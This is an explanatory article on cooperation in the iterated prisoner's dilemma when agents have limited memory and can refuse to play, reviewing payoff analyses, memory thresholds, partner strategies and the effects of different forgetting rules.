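# Cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with limited memory and the option to decline play

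## What is the game, and what do limited memory and refusal add to it?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Game theorists have used it since the 1950s as a standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the players meet repeatedly and can react to what happened before. Some models of the iterated game also place each agent in a population too large for it to remember everyone, and let it refuse to play with a partner it distrusts.

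According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation came up with the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other.

### The payoffs

Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives what an agent earns, with the values most of the models use.

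| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **The agent defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. An agent should therefore defect whatever it expects its opponent to do. But if both agents defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

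The iterated game adds the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With the values above, a player who takes turns gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 per round from steady cooperation.

### What repetition changes

When two players expect to meet again, defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. The best-known strategy that uses this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over *n* rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of *n* + 4. An agent that always cooperates earns 3*n*. The totals are equal after two rounds, and after ten rounds the cooperator has 30 and the defector 14.

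Cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is last. Neither player can punish a last-round defection, so both defect in that round. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Most work on the iterated game therefore leaves the number of rounds uncertain.

Tit-for-tat never outscores the partner it is playing. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, it earns 9 points and the defector earns 14. It does well in a population because it so often earns 3 points a round with other cooperative strategies. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament in which every program played every other, and tit-for-tat came first. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants, who all knew the results of the first. It has done less well since then, finishing fourteenth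 of 50 entries in the closest later rerun. A strategy's score depends heavily on which other strategies are present.

Tit-for-tat punishes a defector by defecting in return. In most models that combine refusal with limited memory, agents can't do this. Each agent cooperates with a fixed probability, whoever its partner is, and the past affects only whether it agrees to play. An agent is called a cooperator if its probability of cooperating is above one half and a defector if it is below. A "pure" cooperator always cooperates, and a "pure" defector never does.

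### Remembering rounds and remembering partners

Cetin and Bingol (2018), in *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation*, use tit-for-tat to distinguish memory length from memory size. Memory length is the number of past rounds with one partner that a strategy takes into account. It is one for tit-for-tat, which uses only the partner's last move. Memory size, written M, is the number of other agents that one agent can remember. An agent playing tit-for-tat among 99 others must recognise each of them and remember each one's last move, so it needs M = 99. Dividing M by the population size N gives the memory ratio μ, so an agent that can remember 30 others in a population of 100 has μ = 0.3.

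A short memory length can be harmless. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that when two players face each other indefinitely and one looks back only one round, the other gains nothing by looking back further. For any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy that uses only the last round would give both players the same scores. No comparable result holds for a small memory size. A tit-for-tat player that has lost its entry for a defector treats the defector as a stranger, cooperates and earns 0 a second time.

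Recent theory also suggests that recognising individuals is important. In a 2026 paper covered by Neuroscience News in *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition*, Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel found that high levels of cooperation can evolve if agents vary their willingness to cooperate from one opponent to another. The mechanism requires agents to recognise the same opponent consistently over several encounters, but it does not require kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. The result concerns how an agent plays against a given opponent, so it does not test the effect of refusal.

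*Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with limited attention* (Çetin and Bingol, 2014) introduced a limit on memory size to the models with refusal, motivated by markets with more sellers than any buyer can keep track of. Its agents, and those in later models, have a fixed number of memory slots, each holding one opponent. In the later versions, each slot stores the number of times that opponent has cooperated and the number of times it has defected. These counts can cover any number of games, so memory length is unlimited, but the order of the moves is lost.

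### Refusing, approaching, leaving and abstaining

Models that give agents some say over their games differ in what the agents may decide, and this determines what they have to remember.

Refusal means declining to play a randomly matched partner. Both agents then earn the refusal payoff, which is 0 unless stated otherwise. An agent that accepts strangers by default needs to remember only the defectors it has met, because it will still accept a cooperator it has forgotten.

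With the standard payoffs, a cooperator gains nothing directly by refusing to play a pure defector, because refusing and being exploited both score 0. Refusal lowers only the defector's score. If a pure cooperator with no memory is paired with a pure defector for thirty games, the defector scores 150. If the cooperator remembers the first game and refuses the other twenty-nine, the defector scores 5. The cooperator scores 0 in both cases and gets its points from other cooperators, 90 from each over thirty games. Whether cooperators outscore defectors therefore depends on whether they can remember enough defectors.

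An agent needs a fuller record to choose whom to approach than to know whom to avoid, because it has to rank the other agents. In the model Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues present in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, each agent keeps an expected payoff for every other agent. After each interaction, it updates that expectation to a weighted average of the old value and the latest payoff. Each round, it makes an offer to the agent from which it expects the highest payoff, if that expectation meets a minimum tolerance level, and it refuses offers from agents below that level. A refused agent receives a special payoff, and an agent that neither makes nor accepts offers receives a "wallflower" payoff. With thirty agents, each one stores 29 expectations and never has to forget any.

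Leaving means ending a partnership and being matched with someone new. It can work with very little memory, since an agent that leaves after a defection needs to know only what its partner just did. But a defector can also leave and be matched with a partner who knows nothing about it.

Abstaining means taking a fixed payoff instead of playing, whoever the opponent is. It requires no memory of individuals, only an estimate of how likely opponents in general are to cooperate. The fixed payoff usually lies between P and R, so an agent that expects a defection does better to abstain than to defect in return. If the refusal payoff is 0, which is below P, the agent does better to defect. Two defectors earn 1 each if they play and nothing if either refuses.

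### How one offered game runs

*Getting recommendation is not always better* (Cinar and Bingol, 2019) and *Optimism brings accurate perception in iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Görkem and Bingol, 2021) use much the same basic procedure. One offered game goes as follows.

1. The simulation draws two agents at random and offers them a game.
2. Each agent looks for the other in its memory. If it finds an entry, it works out the perceived cooperation ratio *t* = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of remembered games with the other agent and *c* is the number in which the other cooperated.
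3. An agent accepts if *t* is above one half and refuses otherwise. It accepts a stranger. (In models with recommendations it first asks the agents it remembers for their own estimates of the stranger, and accepts without further ado only if none of them has one.)
4. A single refusal cancels the game. Both agents earn 0 and their counts stay as they were.
5. If both accept, each cooperates or defects according to its own fixed probability, typically 0.9 for cooperators and 0.1 for defectors, and they collect their payoffs.
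6. Each agent adds the other's move to its counts. A new partner needs a new entry, and if the memory is full the agent first drops someone, following its forgetting rule.

The simulation repeats this until there have been an average of τ offers per pair. With N = 100 there are 4,950 pairs, so the usual τ = 30 means 148,500 offers, many of which end in a refusal.

The extra 1 and 2 in the formula for *t* come from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few observations. They pull the estimate towards one half when there are few games to go on. One cooperation in one game gives *t* = 2/3, and ten in ten games give 11/12. With the cut-off at one half, the formula gives the same verdict on a remembered agent as the plain ratio *c*/*n*. The choice of formula can change the verdict when agents average several estimates or use another cut-off.

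A single defection in a first game gives *t* = 1/3, and the agent then refuses to play that opponent until it forgets them, because a cancelled game produces no new evidence. This is harmless in the 2014 model of Çetin and Bingol, where all agents are pure and one game reveals an agent's type. But if cooperators defect one time in ten, the chance that at least one of two cooperators defects in their first game is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and a pair that would have done well together then stops playing.

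The models also differ in whether defectors refuse to play. In Cinar and Bingol's simulations, defectors turn down opponents they remember as defectors. Görkem and Bingol have defectors accept every game, reasoning that they have nothing to lose when no payoff is negative. Defectors then keep earning 1 from each other, which makes it harder for cooperators to compete, so payoffs from the two models are not directly comparable.

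### Outscoring defectors and spreading

"Cooperation wins" can mean two things in this literature. One is that cooperators earn more than defectors by the end of the run, in a population whose members never change type. The usual measure is the payoff ratio φ, which is the cooperators' average payoff divided by the average payoff of the whole population. If φ is above 1, cooperators have outscored defectors. For example, if half the population are cooperators and φ = 1.2, defectors earned 0.8 of the average, so cooperators earned 50% more than defectors. Comparisons of this kind are used with the 2014, 2019 and 2021 models, and Cinar and Bingol call theirs non-evolutionary.

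It can also mean that cooperation spreads when success determines who is in the next generation. Under the most common selection rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a strategy's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by the ratio of its score to the average score. For cooperators as a group, that ratio is φ. If they make up half the population and φ is 1.2, they make up 60 percent of the next generation.

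So under this rule, a payoff ratio above 1 implies growth for one generation but not necessarily after that, because selection changes the makeup of the population, and φ depends on that makeup. Selection may also change the memories that allowed cooperators to outscore defectors.

In Cetin and Bingol's 2018 model, each of 100 agents inherits a memory ratio and a defection rate from a single parent, with occasional mutations, and agents with higher scores are more likely to reproduce. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first generation had random traits, with averages near one half. At first defection became rarer, as expected if refusal works. But average memory kept shrinking, and once it was small enough, defection began to rise. The population ended up close to having no memory and always defecting.

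The payoffs explain much of this. An agent that refuses a defector gains nothing itself, but it lowers the defector's score, which benefits every cooperator in the population. An agent that wrongly refuses a cooperator loses the 3 points it would probably have earned. Cooperators with small memories therefore do slightly better than those with large ones, as long as other agents keep the defectors in check. A simulation that holds memory fixed cannot show this effect, however high its payoff ratio.

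Something similar can happen to tit-for-tat. When Axelrod let the entries of his second tournament reproduce according to their scores, tit-for-tat was the most common after a thousand generations and still growing fastest, but no new strategies could enter. In a population of mostly tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators do just as well as everyone else, so they could enter and multiply, and defectors could then exploit them.

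A payoff comparison can also mislead in the other direction. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated selection among strategies that respond, with some randomness, to the partner's last move. Most runs ended in constant defection. When the starting mix included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, defectors still flourished at first and the reciprocating strategies almost died out. Then the defectors ran short of agents to exploit, and the few remaining reciprocators recovered and displaced them. A more forgiving relative of tit-for-tat later replaced those reciprocators.

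## How much memory does cooperation need?

When agents can refuse to play, cooperators can outscore defectors without remembering everyone. Çetin and Bingol showed this in 2014 with the simplest version of the model, which has 100 agents with the same memory size M. Each agent is a pure cooperator or a pure defector, and all agents, including defectors, refuse to play anyone they remember as a defector. Çetin and Bingol ran the model for every memory size from 0 to 100 and every possible number of defectors, with an average of τ = 2 or τ = 5 offers per pair, and averaged 20 runs of each combination.

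### No memory and full memory

Two cases need no simulation, because simple formulas give the average payoffs when agents remember nobody and when they remember everybody.

Let d be the share of defectors. The simulation makes τN²/2 offers in total, and a share (1 − d)² of them bring two cooperators together. Each of those games pays 3 points to both players. Cooperators earn nothing from any other game, so dividing the points among the (1 − d)N cooperators gives

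cooperators' average = R(1 − d)τN = 3(1 − d)τN.

Memory size does not appear in this formula, because nobody refuses a pure cooperator by mistake and refusing a defector costs a cooperator nothing.

If agents have no memory, nobody refuses a defector. Each defector gets about τN games, earning 5 from cooperators and 1 from other defectors:

defectors' average without memory = [T(1 − d) + Pd]τN = (5 − 4d)τN.

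Without memory, the defectors' average payoff is higher than the cooperators' by (2 − d)τN, so defectors do better however many of them there are.

If agents remember everyone, a defector can play each other agent only once. Provided there are enough offers for every pair to meet, its total is

defectors' average with full memory = T × (number of cooperators) + P × (number of other defectors).

The result no longer depends on the number of offers per pair. Cooperators keep earning from each other for as long as the simulation runs, but a defector stops earning once everyone has met it.

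The table applies these formulas to 50 cooperators and 50 defectors with τ = 5. Çetin and Bingol do not report these figures.

| | No memory | Full memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' average | 750 | 750 |
| Defectors' average | 1,500 | 299 |
| Population average | 1,125 | about 525 |
| Payoff ratio φ | 0.67 | 1.43 |

Full memory moves cooperators from far behind defectors to far ahead of them by lowering defectors' scores, not by raising cooperators' scores. It also cuts the population's average payoff by more than half. When a defector exploits a cooperator, the two earn 5 points in total, but when one refuses the other, they earn 0. A refused agent doesn't get another game instead, so those points are lost. The average defector loses 1,201 points, of which 1,000 would have come from cooperators and 201 from other defectors.

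A payoff ratio above 1 therefore shows which players score higher, but not whether the population is better off. Cooperators gain nothing from remembering defectors only because the sucker's payoff equals the refusal payoff. If the sucker's payoff were lower, remembering defectors would also raise cooperators' own scores.

### The threshold in between

For other memory sizes, the defectors' average depends on how often agents have forgotten a defector by the time they meet it again. Çetin and Bingol found no general formula for this, so they used the simulations instead. For a given share of defectors, they found a critical memory size above which cooperators score higher than defectors and below which they score lower.

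The formulas for the extreme cases help explain where the threshold lies. Defectors earn the same as cooperators when they lose a share (2 − d)/(5 − 4d) of what they would earn without memory, where d is the fraction of defectors in the population. This share is 41 percent if a tenth of the population are defectors, 50 percent if half are, and 79 percent if nine tenths are. When defectors are common, cooperators play fewer games with each other, so refusals must reduce defectors' earnings by more before cooperators come out ahead.

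Even with full memory, refusal can't remove all of defectors' earnings, because an agent has no reason to refuse a defector at their first meeting. If each pair gets five offers on average, full memory removes about 80 percent of defectors' earnings. With an average of two offers, it removes about 57 percent, because first meetings are a larger share of the total.

| Share of defectors d | Loss needed to bring defectors level | Can full memory achieve it at τ = 2? | At τ = 5? |
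|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 59% | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 79% | No | Only just |

By this calculation, no memory size is enough once defectors exceed about 66 percent of the population at τ = 2, or about 91 percent at τ = 5. The calculation agrees with the simulations, in which cooperators did better than defectors over a much larger range of memory sizes and defector shares at τ = 5 than at τ = 2.

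When τ = 2 and there are equal numbers of each type, cooperators earn 300 on average and defectors earn about 260. The full-memory formula gives defectors 299 because it assumes that every pair meets. With an average of two offers per pair, about 13 percent of pairs never do.

The number of memory slots an agent needs also depends on which players it forgets. If it drops entries at random, then once its memory is full it recognises about M in every 100 of the defectors it meets. With equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and τ = 5, it therefore needs room for roughly half the population. It needs less room if it forgets cooperators first.

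In an earlier model, Cox, Sluckin and Steele (1999, *Effects of group size and memory on the evolution of cooperation*) similarly found that cooperation could evolve and remain stable in very large groups, even with few interactions per round. This required players to be able to refuse others and to base their decisions on several past rounds. Cox and colleagues noted that such players would need to store more information about their relationships and have more processing power to use it.

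### How many rounds does an agent need to look back?

If agents can't decline to play, they have to discourage defection through their moves, and memory length then matters. The best mathematical results on this come from *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024), which studies strategies that respond to the opponent's last *n* moves and ignore the player's own.

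They mostly used the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*, and a defector does neither. Two cooperators earn *b* − *c* each, and two defectors earn 0. The game goes on forever, and later rounds count as much as earlier ones.

The aim was to find every strategy that can sustain full cooperation. Such a strategy, which game theorists call a partner strategy, is never the first to defect, and its opponent can't gain by doing anything other than fully cooperating. With one round of memory, a partner strategy always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with a probability of at most 1 − *c*/*b*. If the benefit *b* is three times the cost *c*, it can overlook up to two thirds of defections. Tit-for-tat, which overlooks none, is also a partner strategy.

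For longer memories, the simplest result concerns strategies that only count the opponent's defections in the last *n* rounds. If there were *k* of them, a partner strategy cooperates with a probability of at most

1 − (*k*/*n*)(*c*/*b*).

With three rounds of memory and a benefit of three times the cost, the limits are 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three.

Each remembered defection thus lowers the limit by *c*/(*nb*), which is just enough to cancel the gain from defecting. A player who defects once saves *c*, but the other player remembers the defection for *n* rounds, and in each of them the defector's chance of receiving *b* falls by *c*/(*nb*). The expected loss is *n* × *c*/(*nb*) × *b* = *c*. A longer memory doesn't change how much punishment is needed, but allows a player to spread it over more rounds.

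A strategy with two rounds of memory can also react differently to a defection in the last round than to one in the round before. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that only the average of its probabilities of cooperating in these two cases matters, and that this average must be at most 1 − *c*/(2*b*). Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, breaks this condition. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers a punishment, and earns *b* in one round and *b* − *c* in the next.

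Proving that a strategy is a partner strategy means accounting for infinitely many possible responses by the opponent, including ones with a much longer memory. Glynatsi and colleagues reduced these to a finite number in two steps. First, if a player reacts only to its opponent's last *n* moves, the opponent can do just as well by looking only at its own last *n* moves. Second, at least one of the opponent's best responses involves no randomness. This leaves 16 responses to check for two rounds of memory and at most 256 for three. In the donation game, many of these are redundant, so two checks are enough for two rounds and five for three.

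The preprint of Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) also gives the conditions for other payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that remembers one round can cooperate after a defection with a probability of at most 1/3 if its opponent is to gain nothing by defecting. Under the same condition, a player that counts defections over two rounds can cooperate with probability 2/3 after one defection and 4/9 after two. Longer memory allows a milder response to an isolated defection, which could be useful if players sometimes defect by accident.

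Punishment can even be delayed. Cooperating for the first *k* rounds and then copying the move the opponent made *k* rounds earlier is also a partner strategy. Against any opponent, its long-run average payoff equals the opponent's. If the opponent averaged more than 3, both players would, and the payoffs make that impossible. This works for any delay, but only because the game never ends and later payoffs count as much as earlier ones.

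One round is therefore enough to sustain cooperation in principle, though a player still needs a record of every opponent.

### Does longer memory help cooperation to evolve?

A strategy that could sustain cooperation may still fail to spread. To test whether such strategies spread, Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 100 players who copy more successful players, starting from a population that always defects. New strategies appeared rarely and had random cooperation probabilities. Cooperation became common only where partner strategies did, and it increased as memory grew from one round to three. The increase was much smaller for strategies that only count defections.

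This may be partly because longer memory makes partner strategies easier to find by chance. If the cost of cooperation is low enough, partner strategies take up more of the space of possible strategies than those that maintain mutual defection, and this difference grows with memory length. A random new strategy is then more likely to be close to one that supports cooperation.

This benefit may depend on the small population and the rarity of new strategies. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) studied players who remember both players' moves in the last round. With 100 players and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of one in 100, the population reached the highest possible payoff in every version he tried. Remembering a second round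 made a difference only in the snowdrift game, a related game in which a player does best by doing the opposite of its opponent.

Frequent mutation helps cooperation start by soon introducing strategies like tit-for-tat, which can invade a population of defectors. In a large cooperative population, it also maintains a variety of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation that allows defectors to return. In a population of 100, however, more mutation made cooperative periods shorter.

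Nowak's result required many of the new strategies to have cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1. Without this bias, few games reached the highest payoff. But when every probability had to be close to 0 or 1, players needed two rounds of memory in the prisoner's dilemma instead of one. A player with one round of memory seems to need intermediate probabilities, such as forgiving a third of defections, to do what a player with two rounds can do with a nearly fixed rule.

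Who meets whom also matters. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, analysed players who interact with and copy only their neighbours in a network. They calculated how large the benefit must be, relative to the cost, for cooperation to be more common than defection. Their formulas show that in a network where the benefit must be 10 times the cost if neighbours play only once, endless repetition without errors lowers this to 3.4 times if players react only to the neighbour's last move, and to about 1.9 times if they also take their own last move into account. These figures are for strategies without randomness.

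Looking back two or three rounds makes cooperation even easier, but only if the game is likely to continue, because short relationships don't provide enough history for a longer memory to help. For fixed rules that react only to the other player's last move, any errors removed the benefit of repetition. The analysis assumes that payoffs only slightly influence whom players copy, so it doesn't cover cases where that influence is strong.

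Evidence is mixed on whether longer memory spreads. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) reports simulations in which strategies could use up to three rounds of each player's past moves. In well-mixed populations, when both the population and the benefit of cooperation were large, strategies evolved longer memories than chance alone would produce. When either was small, there was little cooperation and memories were shorter than chance would produce.

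Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, found that a player with less memory can outscore one with more. They paired players who learn by trying random strategies and tend to keep those that earn higher payoffs. Some could remember only the opponent's last move, and others could also remember their own. The table shows their average payoffs when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the opponent's by 1.

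| | Against a player who remembers both moves | Against a player who remembers one move |
|---|---|---|
| **Remembers both moves** | 0.135 | 0.091 |
| **Remembers one move** | 0.142 | 0.114 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma because a player earns more by remembering less, whatever the opponent's memory, but two players with more memory earn more than two with less. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to the speed of learning, because when cooperation is costly, a player with fewer strategies to explore sooner finds the ones that defect. When cooperation costs less, such as a fifth of the benefit, a player with less memory still outscores an opponent with more, but a player earns more by remembering more if the opponent remembers both moves.

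More memory can also reduce cooperation across a whole population. Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel (2012), in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, simulated agents on a network that learn about others' past behaviour from their own games and from their neighbours. Each agent could use information only from its last *h* interactions. Cooperation did not survive in the long run if *h* was too small. Societies could become largely cooperative with a memory of about 5 to 10 periods, but longer memories reduced cooperation.

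In the working-paper version of *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, selection acted on altruists, defectors and conditional cooperators. Cooperation required a combination of local interaction, information from neighbours, direct experience and limited memory. Long memory may be harmful because conditional cooperators defect against agents with bad records and so acquire bad records themselves. Forgetting would let them start again. The pure cooperators in Çetin and Bingol's model never have a bad record, so forgetting cannot help them in this way.

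### Remembering payoffs while learning

Models in which players copy each other usually assume another kind of memory. A player deciding whether to copy someone compares its own average payoff with theirs, over every round and every opponent, even though it may remember only one round when choosing its next move.

Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, tested what happens if players have less information about payoffs. In the most extreme case, a player compares only what it and the other player earned in the last round each of them played. The simulations used 100 players whose strategies react to the opponent's last move. They played a donation game that almost always continued for another round.

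How forgiving a cooperative population can be depends on whether players compare their average payoffs or only their payoffs from the last round. Suppose one player always defects, and everyone else cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *q*. In a long game, the defector earns *b* in a fraction *q* of rounds and 0 in the rest. If players compare averages, the defector does worse than the others as long as *q* is below 1 − *c*/*b*. If they compare only the last round, the defector looks more successful whenever its last opponent forgave it. Cooperation then holds only if *q* is below 1/2, however large the benefit *b* is.

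With a benefit of 10 times the cost, the limit falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the average cooperation rate fell from 98 to 51 percent. With a benefit of three times the cost, the limit falls only from 0.67 to 0.5, and cooperation fell from 52 to 37 percent. Populations of defectors also lasted longer. With the benefit at 10 times the cost, an average of 798 new strategies had to appear before one displaced constant defection, up from 159 when players compared average payoffs.

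Remembering just one more payoff recovers most of the lost cooperation.

| Payoffs a player remembers | Cooperation, benefit 3 times cost | Cooperation, benefit 10 times cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last round of one game | 37% | 51% |
| Last two rounds of one game | 49% | 85% |
| Last round of two games | 50% | 86% |
| Last two rounds of two games | 50% | 91% |
| Average over one whole game | 51% | 96% |
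| Average over all games | 52% | 98% |

The reason is that being forgiven once is no longer enough to make defection look more profitable than cooperation. With two remembered payoffs, a defector that was forgiven once has a total of *b*, while a cooperator has 2(*b* − *c*), which is higher whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. In that case, the defector earns more only if its opponents forgave it both times, which has probability *q*². This probability is below one half when *q* is below about 0.71, compared with 0.5 when players remember a single payoff.

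## Which opponents should an agent forget?

Once an agent's memory is full, its forgetting rule affects how many defectors it will recognise later, so the same memory size can give very different results. Çetin and Bingol's 2014 paper compared five forgetting rules in a population of pure cooperators and pure defectors, with every agent following the same rule:

- Forget cooperators: drop a random agent from among the remembered cooperators.
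- Forget defectors: drop a random agent from among the remembered defectors.
- Forget at random: drop any remembered agent with equal probability.
- Coin flip: pick one of the two types by flipping a coin, then drop a random agent of that type.
- Forget the majority: drop an agent of whichever type is more common in the population.

Çetin and Bingol called one rule better than another if cooperators outscored defectors over a larger range of memory sizes and defector shares. By this standard, forgetting cooperators was the best rule and forgetting defectors the worst.

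Because these agents accept strangers, they lose nothing by forgetting a cooperator, but a forgotten defector can exploit them again. Pure cooperators earn the same on average under every rule, so the ranking depends only on how well each rule limits the defectors' earnings.

The table shows roughly what share of the defectors an agent with 30 memory slots recognises in a population of 100. These figures are calculated from the rules, not taken from the paper. They assume that memories have been full for some time, and that an agent forgets an opponent of the other type if it remembers none of the type it is supposed to forget.

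| Forgetting rule | 40 defectors in the population | 60 defectors in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Forget cooperators | 75% | 50% |
| Forget at random | 30% | 30% |
| Coin flip | 12% | 42% |
| Forget the majority | 75% | Almost none |
| Forget defectors | Almost none | Almost none |

An agent using the coin-flip rule forgets defectors and cooperators equally often, but it adds more of whichever type has more members it doesn't know. Its memory therefore settles where the two unknown groups are the same size. With 60 defectors and 40 cooperators, this happens when it remembers 25 defectors and 5 cooperators, which leaves 35 of each unknown. This pattern fits the simulations, in which the coin flip did better than random forgetting when defectors were in the majority and worse when they were in the minority.

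When most agents are defectors, remembering only the few cooperators doesn't help an agent in this model, because it accepts everyone it doesn't remember. Remembering only the rarer type could save memory, but here it would help only if the agent assumed that everyone else was a defector and refused to play with them.

People seem to remember the rarer type of partner better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011) had participants play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of 20 computer partners. Some partners always defected, and the others, the cooperators, played tit-for-tat. Participants remembered whichever type was rarer better, both ten minutes and a week later. They could not refuse to play, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of memory would have protected them from defectors.

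### Cooperators that sometimes defect

The ranking of the three simplest rules stays the same when cooperators cooperate 90 percent of the time and defectors 10 percent. Cinar and Bingol tested this with equal numbers of each type. Without recommendations, cooperators began to outscore defectors at a memory ratio of about 0.3 when they forgot cooperators first, but needed a ratio above 0.5 when they forgot defectors first or forgot at random.

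These thresholds are close to those calculated for pure types. With equal numbers of each type, cooperators earn as much as defectors when refusals halve defectors' earnings, so agents must recognise about half of the defectors. In a population of 100, that takes roughly 25 slots if agents forget cooperators, 50 if they forget at random, and 75 if they forget defectors. When agents forget defectors, cooperators fill the first 50 slots, so only the remaining 25 can hold defectors for long.

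But forgetting cooperators has a drawback that doesn't arise when every agent either always cooperates or always defects. An agent can only forget those it *perceives* as cooperators. If a cooperator happens to defect in its first game, the other agent records it as a defector and keeps it in memory, but forgets cooperators that did cooperate when it needs room for new entries.

Cooperators that have behaved well are also at risk of being misjudged, because after an agent forgets them, their next game counts as a first game again. A cooperator that defects one time in ten has a 52 percent chance of defecting in at least one of seven first games. An agent that forgets cooperators therefore gradually fills its memory with cooperators it has misjudged.

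Görkem and Bingol looked at what agents remembered at the end of such a simulation. In their model, defectors accept every game and cooperators can ask for recommendations. A cooperator with 20 memory slots and the forget-cooperators rule remembered about 7 cooperators and 13 defectors on average, but perceived fewer than one of the 20 as a cooperator. About a third of the agents it refused to play because of what it remembered were therefore cooperators. The payoff ratio was 0.56, so cooperators earned far less than defectors.

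Random forgetting avoids this bias because an agent is as likely to forget a misjudged cooperator as anyone else. Görkem and Bingol still found that forgetting cooperators worked better when agents took longer to judge their opponents, for example by using a trial period.

### Mixing the rules in one population

In all of these simulations, every agent used the same forgetting rule. Turker and Bingol (2021), in *Forgiveness is an Adaptation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory*, also tested what happens when agents with different rules play each other. They compared six rules. One was random forgetting, and with the others an agent drops:

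- the most cooperative opponent, meaning the one with the highest perceived cooperation ratio *t*
- the least cooperative opponent, with the lowest *t*
- the least predictable opponent, whose *t* is closest to one half
- the opponent it has played most often
- the opponent it has played least often.

The first two are refined versions of forgetting cooperators and forgetting defectors, in which an agent drops the most extreme member of the group instead of a random one.

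Turker and Bingol gave agents 21 different cooperation probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Each population had 126 agents. In a uniform population, all agents used the same rule, with six agents at each probability. A mixed population had one agent for every combination of probability and rule. Turker and Bingol tested memory ratios from 0 to 1, with an average of 30 offers per pair, and averaged 50 runs of each setting. All agents refused to play with opponents they perceived as defectors.

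In uniform populations with memory ratios below about 0.75, the results resembled the earlier ones. Cooperators did better by forgetting the most cooperative opponent than by forgetting at random, and worse still by forgetting the least cooperative. Above 0.75, random forgetting worked better than forgetting the most cooperative opponent, and above 0.90, forgetting the least cooperative did too. Forgetting the least predictable opponent gave the steadiest results across memory sizes.

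In mixed populations, the ranking reversed. Cooperators that forgot the least cooperative opponent earned the most at every memory ratio where forgetting occurred, followed by those that forgot the opponent they had played least. Cooperators that forgot the most cooperative opponent earned the least.

The rules based on the number of games gave similar results to those based on cooperation. Agents stop playing opponents they perceive as defectors, so they tend to have played these opponents least and cooperators most.

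The reversal doesn't seem to depend on the details of the set-up. Turker and Bingol got similar results with the original versions of forgetting cooperators and forgetting defectors, and with the cooperation probabilities that Cinar and Bingol used. A uniform population of only 21 agents, one for each probability, gave the same results as a population of 126.

### Why does the ranking reverse?

Turker and Bingol attribute this to agents misjudging each other. Even an agent that cooperates 95 percent of the time may defect in its first game, and an opponent that remembers this will refuse to play it again. An agent that forgets apparent defectors gives such partners a second chance. Turker and Bingol argue that with a large memory, these second chances are worth more than the protection from remembering defectors.

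Misjudgement is common in the simulations. Ten of the 21 cooperation probabilities are above one half, and agents with these probabilities defect in 22 percent of their first games on average. About one in five strangers that defect in a first game is a cooperator.

Evidence also suggests that misjudgement harms agents. In mixed populations, cooperators using four of the six rules did better at memory ratios of 0.90 and 0.95 than at 1, where agents never forget anyone. This is consistent with some forgetting helping agents to correct their mistakes.

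But misjudgement can't explain the reversal by itself, because agents misjudge opponents in uniform populations too. Agents that forget the least cooperative opponent also give second chances in those populations, yet for most memory sizes, cooperators using this rule do worse than those using the opposite rule. Turker and Bingol add that a weak rule can look good when everyone else's is also weak. This justifies testing the rules against each other, but it doesn't explain why forgetting defectors should be the stronger rule.

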